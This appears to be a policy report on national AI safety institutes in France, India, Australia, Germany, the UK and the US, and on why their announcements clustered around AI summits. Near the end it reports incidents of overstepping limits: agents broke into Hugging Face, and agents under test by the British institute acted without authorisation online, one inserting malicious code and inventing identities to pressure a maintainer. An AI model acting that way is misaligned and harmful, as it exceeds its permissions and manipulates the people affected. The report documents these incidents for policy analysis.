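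SEPIA is the fourth project on regulation and seems to be the most advanced. ANSSI leads it, working with Inria, LNE, AMIAD and the licensed laboratories that already test the security of computer products in France. The partners had begun cataloguing known attacks on AI systems and possible countermeasures before the roadmap came out. After this first step, they will develop evaluations and penetration tests, in which a tester tries to break into a system as an attacker would. Outside auditors, probably certified by ANSSI, are to carry out these tests.

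This plan suits an institute without staff, because the state only has to write the method and check the auditors. But SEPIA only covers whether someone can attack an AI product. The projects on systemic risks cover whether a model could help someone attack a hospital or a power station.

LeMagIT notes that outsiders generally have to rely on developers' own assessments of the gravest systemic risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To provide a counterweight, INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and assemble test data. A second project applies the same approach to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A third is meant to strengthen France's place in the international network, with which INESIA could share the results.

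These three projects come closest to what the British and American institutes were founded to do. But the steps LeMagIT describes are mostly preparation, and INESIA could complete them without access to any unreleased models.

The rest of the roadmap was less specific. Under "performance and reliability", INESIA was to organise open competitions on particular evaluation tasks for French and foreign participants, but it had not settled the details. The shared strand included following new research, holding an annual scientific meeting, and building software and hardware for testing AI systems. These tools could turn a series of joint projects into a lasting capacity to test models, although one of INESIA's members would have to own them.

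Four of the roadmap's eleven projects concern regulation, and only one concerns the international network. This also suggests that France's main purpose in creating an institute was not to have a counterpart to foreign institutes at summits. The emphasis on regulation is consistent with the earlier French plans, almost all of which referred to the AI Act.

LeMagIT mainly criticized the roadmap for giving no public dates for the most important results, so outsiders will find it hard to tell before the end of 2027 whether a project is late. It was fairly forgiving of the institute's slow start, since the regulation the institute was supposed to support was late too. Chappaz had promised that France would name its supervisory authorities by August 2025, but the government did not designate them until September.

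In February 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems were still due to apply from 2 August that year. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This gave INESIA more than a year of extra time to develop the test methods that Inria had expected it to supply for those requirements.

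### The €13.5 million programme

On 22 September 2026, Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme to assess the security and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, describes the programme as part of France 2030 and of Inria's role as a programme agency. In that role, Inria organises digital research for the whole country as well as in its own laboratories.

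The notice does not mention INESIA, but the new programme is very probably connected to it. The programme looks like the national research programme that Fabien Le Voyer of Inria had put first among INESIA's missions, and its money comes from the investment plan that was also supposed to fund INESIA. If the programme is funded from INESIA's €36 million, it would use 37.5% of the total and leave €22.5 million for everything else. LaLIST does not name the budget line, so this is a guess.

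If the programme belongs to INESIA, its funding is the largest known sum put to use for the institute's purposes. It came almost 20 months after the launch, about as long as the slowest of the older schemes took to reach a first commitment. A government that had wanted INESIA only for show at the summit would have had little reason to fund such research a year and a half later. But Inria had been working on evaluation for years and might well have obtained money for the subject without INESIA.

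### More projects in India, but no constituted institute

The Indian government's 2026 descriptions of its institute are hard to reconcile. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that the institute "is working to build AI safety, security, and trust". The magazine also reported that the original eight projects were under way and that the government was evaluating others.

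On 7 October, however, Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, told a technology conference in New Delhi that 13 projects were in place under the "Safe and Trusted" pillar, and that the Mission intended to add more after the AI Safety Institute was formally constituted, according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026). This suggests that the institute still did not formally exist 615 days after Ashwini Vaishnaw announced it.

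Shrivastava did not explain what formal constitution would involve, but it would normally mean an official order that establishes a body and says who runs it. The magazine's present tense is defensible only if "the institute" refers to the projects under the pillar, which had certainly begun. The wording would have misled a reader who imagined an office with a director and a team of testers.

The increase from eight projects to 13 is better evidence of progress by the IndiaAI Mission than by the institute. MeitY chose the first eight before it announced the institute. The other five probably came from its second call for projects, whose themes match those of the projects the magazine described as under evaluation. The date of their selection is unclear because the magazine may have been repeating an older text. Either way, the ministry expanded the programme without a constituted institute.

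The institute also had no director in its first year. MeitY advertised the post in May 2026, about 16 months after the announcement, according to an opinion article in the Hindustan Times by Rudra Chaudhuri, a vice president at the Indian policy initiative Global Innovation Square. Writing around the beginning of October, Chaudhuri treated the appointment as still to be made and warned against delay.

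MeitY could set up other AI bodies much faster. In November 2025, India published guidelines on AI governance, with seven principles and recommendations on subjects including risk mitigation and institutions. Mint (2026) reports that the ministry acted on them in April 2026, about five months later, by setting up an AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate the work of different ministries. It also set up a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to give advice. The safety institute, almost ten months older than the guidelines, was still waiting in October.

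The comparison is a little unfair to the ministry, because a group that coordinates ministries needs few staff of its own and no laboratory or agreements with developers. But India had also found large sums for AI research institutions. New India Samachar lists 990 crore rupees for three AI centres of excellence and 500 crore for a fourth, at IIT Madras, and gives no figure for the safety institute on the same page. General slowness therefore explains less of the delay in India than in France. The ministry seems either to have found the institute unusually hard to set up or to have given it low priority.

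### Can India test models for itself?

Chaudhuri's main claim is that India cannot yet check for itself the most important models or the standards that will govern them. His reason is that no Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to testing models for Indian users and publishing independent assessments. He writes that officials and executives constantly ask whether a model is safe in Indian conditions and works in Indian languages. He reports that army officers want to know whether a model built in India is suitable for them, and he argues that the company selling a military system should not be the only one to vet it.

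He also makes a diplomatic argument. Several groups are writing AI standards, including the UN, a US-led coalition, a China-led organisation and the largest developers. India has a voice in most of these forums, but he thinks it will carry little weight without test results of its own. A working institute could produce benchmarks for developing countries, because tests designed in London or San Francisco cover their languages and risks poorly.

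A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers can compare different models. Ayush reported that Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the October conference that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark till date". His university has one of the first eight projects that the programme supports under its "Safe and Trusted" pillar. A single counterexample would refute his claim. Chaudhuri writes more cautiously that work on Indian benchmarks is under way, but that they need an institution able to test models against them.

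The 13 projects are a partial answer to both critics. Indian researchers can examine a system for bias or audit an algorithm, and some are building tools for this, but none has the job of examining each important model as it appears. Chaudhuri is persuasive on this narrower point, and his case doesn't rest on his word alone, since Shrivastava had confirmed that the institute was not yet constituted.

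Shrivastava said that proper regulation and guardrails were urgently needed, and pointed to Mythos, a restricted model from Anthropic, and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He also wanted India to take part in international talks on AI safety instead of leaving them to the United States and China. The Indian government thus had stronger reasons for an institute in October 2026 than when it announced one, but it still had not finished creating it.

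### Haste, delay and the British example

Some of this record suggests hurried announcements. France launched INESIA before choosing an operator for its money, and the members took another year to publish a joint plan. India announced its institute 16 months before advertising for a director. The two governments might have settled these matters first if they had been working to their own timetables.

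In France, however, this order of events was not unusual. The government had announced the other AI schemes long before it was ready to fund them, and most of those announcements had nothing to do with an AI summit. INESIA's slow start is compatible with the claim that the summit fixed the launch date, but is only weak evidence for it. The roadmap, SEPIA and the budget count against the claim that France created INESIA purely for display.

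India's record better fits the idea that the announcement was empty, but it doesn't fit the idea that the announcement was made for the summit, because the ministry made almost no use of the institute at the Paris summit. After the ministry included the unfinished plan in its press event, it had no deadline for completing the plan.

The British institute is a useful check on both readings, because it came out of the Bletchley Park summit and did not decline afterwards. Chaudhuri describes it in the Hindustan Times as probably the most capable institute in the world, with partnerships with Google DeepMind and other developers. About 13 months after its announcement, it had taken part in the international network's first joint test. The same length of time after their own announcements, INESIA was publishing its first roadmap and the Indian institute had not yet advertised for a director.

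An announcement timed for a summit can therefore lead to a serious institution, so slow progress elsewhere doesn't prove that a summit was the motive. Britain was better prepared, because its institute took over a taskforce whose members already worked together. The institute's budget for a single year was also larger than the total France had programmed for INESIA. Neither France nor India started with a central team whose main job was to test models, and in autumn 2026 India was still looking for someone to build one.

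## Whether and why institute announcements stopped clustering around summits

In the twenty months after the Paris summit, only Australia and Germany seem to have announced new national AI safety institutes, Australia in November 2025 and Germany in June 2026. Both announcements came more than two months before or after the nearest summit. Two cases are too few to show that governments had stopped timing announcements around summits, so the reasons for the timing matter more than the dates.

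### Australia and Germany

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced the country's AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) gives the reasons for the date. Officials cleared this briefing the day before the announcement and later released it with many passages blacked out. The announcement fell in AI Week, on the day of an industry group's event at the National Press Club. The government was due to publish its National AI Plan a week later, and the plan made the institute a key part of its approach to regulation. The Australian government (2025) also mentioned AI Week and the plan in its public statement. The governing Labor Party had also promised such a body before the last election, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching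 an AI safety institute* (2025).

In the released passages, the officials connected the institute only with past AI summits, writing that it would reaffirm the commitments Australia had made by signing the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Paris statement. Those passages don't mention the AI Impact Summit, which India was to host in Delhi in February 2026. The blacked-out passages might, but the timetable suggests that nobody was trying to have the institute ready for it. The department's deadline for the most complex function, testing frontier models in-house, was 30 April, after the summit.

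The briefing mentions a meeting of the international network in San Diego on 4 and 5 December, nine days after Australia announced its institute. France announced INESIA ten days before the Paris summit, so Australia's announcement would look just as deliberately timed if the San Diego meeting had been a summit. The officials treated the meeting as a chance to make the institute better known abroad, and gave no sign that it had determined the date of the announcement.

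Germany's National Security Council, chaired by the chancellor, decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an institute, and the government announced the decision the same day. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as implementing a commitment from the Seoul summit, although the Seoul text only stated an ambition. That text may have given the government a reason to act at some point, but it was already more than two years old and can't explain why the government acted in June 2026.

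Germany's institute began as a "virtual" body, drawing on staff of the federal cybersecurity office, BSI, and the Federal Network Agency, which also enforces the AI Act in Germany. A spokesperson said in early August that this core was already working. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, without a photo call or ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. Such a quiet launch strongly suggests that the government did not intend the institute as a summit deliverable.

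The table lists the two new institutes and the main changes to existing bodies. Distances in time from the Delhi summit are ranges that cover all of February 2026.

| Event | Date | Occasion | Days from the Paris or Delhi summit, whichever is nearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New institutes** | | | |
| Australia announces its institute | 25 November 2025 | National AI Week | 68–95 before Delhi |
| Germany decides on its institute | 8 June 2026 | Meeting of the National Security Council | 100–127 after Delhi |
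| Germany formally announces the launch | 31 August 2026 | Notice from two ministries | 184–211 after Delhi |
| **Changes to existing bodies** | | | |
| UK institute changes its name | 14 February 2025 | Munich Security Conference | 3 after Paris |
| US institute changes its name and tasks | 3 June 2025 | Statement by the commerce secretary | 112 after Paris |
| International network confirms its new name | 9 December 2025 | After its San Diego meeting | 54–81 before Delhi |
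| UK announces more money for its institute | 24 October 2026 | Run-up to the annual budget | 238–265 after Delhi |

Other governments may have founded institutes that attracted little notice abroad. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) lists eleven places that already have one. Kenya is the only unexpected entry, because in autumn 2024 it had not made clear whether it would found an institute. The list consists of the international network's ten members plus India, so Wählisch may have included Kenya only because it belongs to the network.

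No new institute seems to have come out of the Delhi summit. Kenya is the only country on Wählisch's list, published almost seven months later, that could have announced one there. The closest thing to a Delhi deliverable was INESIA's roadmap, published the same month, which set out work for an institute that was already a year old.

### How much two cases can show

Counting Australia and Germany, ten countries have announced institutes since October 2023. Six of the announcements came within 20 days of a summit, those of the UK, the United States, South Korea, Singapore, India and France. Canada, Japan, Australia and Germany were further away. If the order of the ten had been random, the chance that the last two would both be distant from a summit is

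4/10 × 3/9 = 2/15,

or about 13%. This is too high to rule out luck. It would also have taken only one more announcement, in Delhi, to spoil the pattern.

The comparison is weaker still if hosts are treated separately. The UK, South Korea, France and India each hosted or co-chaired a summit, and each announced its institute at that summit or in the 11 days before it. Australia and Germany had not hosted one. Without the four hosts and co-chairs, six countries remain, and only the United States and Singapore made their announcements close to a summit. If the order were random, the chance that the last two of these six announcements would both fall far from a summit is 4/6 × 3/5, or 40%.

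Much of the earlier clustering may therefore have come from hosts that wanted their own institute in time for their summit. As host of the Delhi summit, India was the one government with an obvious reason to present something there, but it had announced its institute a year earlier and did not use the summit to constitute it formally.

The Australian date is also about as far from a summit as chance would produce. The Paris and Delhi summits were about a year apart, so a date picked at random between them would be about 90 days from the nearer one on average. Australia's was between 68 and 95 days away.

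The drop in the frequency of announcements is clearer than the change in their timing. Eight countries announced institutes in the 15 months up to the end of January 2025, and only two did in the following 20 months. An explanation has to account for both this drop and the shift away from summit dates, but some of the usual explanations account for only one.

### Who was left

Perhaps the governments that wanted an institute already had one. If so, announcements should have become rarer everywhere, including at summits. But this saturation explanation is circular if the only evidence that a government wanted an institute is that it founded one, so testing it requires separate evidence of interest.

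One possible explanation is that most of the countries that supported such institutes at Seoul had already announced their own. Ten countries declared their support in the Seoul texts of May 2024, and by the end of January 2025 all but Australia, Germany and Italy had announced an institute. Australia and Germany did so later. India is the only country in the count that was not among the ten.

This fits saturation very well. Only three likely candidates were left, so the next summit could not have brought another burst of announcements like that of 2023 and 2024, whatever it was about. Saturation also explains why the latecomers needed a push from elsewhere, since most governments that found it easy to set up an institute had already done so.

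This explanation works less well outside the Seoul group. Fifty-eight states signed the Paris statement, and most of them have no institute. Apart from India's own announcement, there doesn't seem to have been the second wave among developing countries that Araujo and colleagues thought Paris might begin, even though a summit in Delhi should have suited it better. Most of these governments may never have wanted an institute. A country without a major AI developer might reasonably prefer to spend its money on computing power or schools and use test results from abroad. But some may have been interested and seen nothing to gain from announcing one at a summit that was no longer mainly about safety.

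Saturation does not explain the timing of Australia's announcement either. Australia was willing and had a plan well under way. It could have waited three months for the Delhi summit, but it preferred to make the announcement to an audience at home.

### Less credit for a safety body

A change in the summits' focus could explain that choice. Announcing a safety institute contributed to the main subject of the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, but not of the one in Paris. If governments expected little credit for announcing an institute at such a summit, they would announce it elsewhere.

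Paris doesn't fit this explanation well. France had chosen the broader agenda long before January 2025, but both France and India announced their institutes in the two weeks before the summit. Other governments may have learned from what happened next, when even the hosts hardly mentioned their institutes. That would explain why announcements clustered around summits up to Paris but not afterwards. However, the released parts of the Australian briefing show no sign of this lesson, and the briefing even cites the Paris statement as a reason for having an institute.

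The Delhi summit was also open to the institutes' staff. The international network planned to meet there to compare lessons and agree priorities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 statement on behalf of the network's members. A new institute could have introduced itself to its counterparts in Delhi, though with a smaller political audience than in 2023.

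The change of emphasis explains why a government with an institute to announce might avoid doing so at a summit, but not why so few governments had one to announce. Saturation explains the small number but not the avoidance of summits, so both explanations could be true.

### New names in London and Washington

The UK and the United States had done the most to spread the idea of an AI safety institute, and in the first half of 2025 both dropped "safety" from their own institutes' names. If other governments had been following their lead, this might have discouraged them from announcing institutes.

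The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name better reflected the institute's work on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) repeated this explanation ten days later in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory.

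Kyle's statement that the institute's work "won't change" was only partly true, because the same press release ruled out a focus on bias, which the government had included in the institute's scope in 2023. The institute did keep testing for dangerous abilities, which was mainly what other governments had copied from it.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presented this as "pro-innovation", and in it Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI stayed inside NIST and kept the job of testing models, under voluntary agreements, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.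 But the department also told it to assess foreign rivals' systems and to represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments.

New institutes were rare, which would fit the loss of these two sponsors having put other governments off. But in that case, any new institutes should also have avoided the word "safety", and two did not. Australia used the original name, AI Safety Institute, after both changes, and Germany put both "safety" and "security" in its institute's name.

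The British institute also became a more attractive model after it changed its name. In May 2026, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* described it as a blueprint for other governments, with about 100 employees and £360 million in public funding. CAISI was to receive only about $10 million that year. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named the British institute as a model for Germany's, and the industry association Bitkom called the German plan an explicit copy, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*.

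The American effort to organise other countries did disappear. Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had convened the network in San Francisco, which gave governments a meeting to prepare for. Lutnick's statement announced nothing similar. The loss of this pressure could explain part of the drop in numbers, although the countries that had responded to it most readily already had institutes.

### From safety institutes to measurement

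In December 2025, after its San Diego meeting, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the speed of AI development. The network kept the same ten members, including the United States. India was not a member, ten months after announcing its institute.

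A network with this name has less need for every member to have a safety institute, since a standards agency or a university laboratory can also contribute to a science of measurement. In a February 2026 statement that fits the name, the members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should define what they want to find out before they start, that others should be able to repeat a test, and that safeguards need testing in several languages. They left open whether an evaluation should start with a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm, which is where an institute founded to look for dangerous abilities would normally start.

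The statement doesn't encourage more governments to found institutes. The network continued its technical work at a later meeting in Seoul, which led to a best-practice document (UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*). Its experts now had regular occasions to meet besides the summits.

However, the network's change came too late to explain the lack of announcements between the Paris summit and Australia's announcement of its institute. The UK government announced the new name two weeks after Australia's announcement and almost ten months after the summit. The change didn't deter Germany either, as joint statements with the UK and France indicate that the German government intends its institute to join the network.

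### The AI Act and national security

Most EU member states may also have decided that they didn't need institutes of their own because the EU's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models and can enforce the AI Act. France and Germany are the only member states known to have announced a national institute. Italy, the only country in the Seoul group still without one, can also rely on the AI Office.

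Germany shows the limits of this route. Pralle and colleagues point out that national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole, so a grave danger to German banks or power stations might not qualify. The German government wanted an institute without regulatory powers to complement the Act, and its June decision was mainly about cybersecurity.

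This separation is harder because the Federal Network Agency is one of the two founding bodies. A company may hesitate to show an unreleased model to testers who work beside the officials enforcing the Act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute should share only general findings with the regulators, and nothing that identifies a developer. They also discuss making it a state-owned company, partly so that it could pay specialists more than the civil service does. These measures would be needed only because the AI Office has not made national institutes redundant.

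In Australia, domestic policy shaped the institute's role and determined when it was announced. The institute sits inside the industry department and supports other regulators, according to Australia's AI Safety Institute. When the government published its national plan, it had to explain how it would handle AI risks, and the institute was part of that explanation.

### Whether incidents replaced summits

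The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was one of a series of break-ins that AI companies disclosed from July to September 2026. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered other organisations' systems during tests. If incidents had replaced summits as the occasion for announcing institutes, some government that lacked an institute should have founded one in response.

Disclosures about the July break-ins can't have caused Germany's institute, because the June decision came first, and the two ministries presented the launch as carrying out that decision. dpa-AFX mentioned the break-ins in its report on the formal announcement of 31 August, but only as the agency's own background. The disclosures may have made the launch more newsworthy.

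An earlier shock, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026, probably did matter. Anthropic restricted access to the model because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to test it. The German government initially had none, as Rhein-Zeitung's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse* reported on the day of the June decision. Wildberger said that the new institute should be able to test models such as Mythos quickly and advise the government on them. According to Wählisch, the plan gained wider attention during a German debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

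Mythos gave the German government a stronger motive to set up an institute than any summit had, because Britain, which had a respected institute, had obtained access that Germany wanted, though researchers had already proposed a German institute in October 2025. Britain's access soon became less certain. In a letter published in September 2026, the British institute reported that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had reviewed them. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was again testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

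The announcement most likely to be a response to the incidents expanded an existing institute. On 24 October 2026 the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly two years' funding at the £66 million a year that Pralle and colleagues report. The government also promised £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which doesn't belong on the list of safety institutes because its purpose is to use AI to detect and track biological threats. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees the lab as part of a British strategy of setting up specialised bodies outside the existing ministries.

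Narayan linked British policy to the incidents in a speech reported in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. He warned that Britain was likely to suffer a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare data, and told companies not to release systems whose risks they couldn't control. But the government announced the £120 million four days before its annual budget, along with money for other AI projects. The incidents probably made the increase easier to justify, and the budget explains the date. Britain's loss of some access to American models may have been another reason to strengthen the institute.

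Incidents can also damage the case for an institute. In July 2026, agents that the British institute was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to Wählisch, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the agents internet access and hadn't actively monitored them. It disclosed the incident and set out to change its practices, but a government considering its own institute would have to weigh the danger of the tests as well as that of the models.

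So far the incidents have helped an existing institute grow but have not led any government to found a new one. It is early to judge, because Germany needed almost three months to go from decision to formal launch, and a government that began planning in August 2026 might have had nothing to announce by the end of October.

### What would decide between saturation and change of emphasis

Both explanations predict that few governments would announce institutes at a summit about action or impact, so more summits of that kind can't show which is right, but a summit that returned to the dangers of advanced AI could. If several governments without institutes announced them in the weeks around it, saturation would be wrong, because some willing governments must have remained. If none did, even though the hosts gave safety as much attention as it had at Bletchley Park, the subject of the Paris and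 Delhi summits would be very unlikely to explain the earlier lack of announcements.

The test would be clearest with governments that started planning an institute before they learned the summit's agenda. Otherwise the summit might have persuaded them to want one, and the test would not show whether any governments had been willing in 2025 and 2026. Italy would be an especially useful case because it supported institutes at the Seoul summit and still seems to have none.

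Australian records might provide an answer sooner. The department blacked out part of its passage on how to announce the institute. If that part shows that officials rejected the Delhi summit because a safety institute would attract little notice there, it would be the first direct evidence for the change of emphasis.
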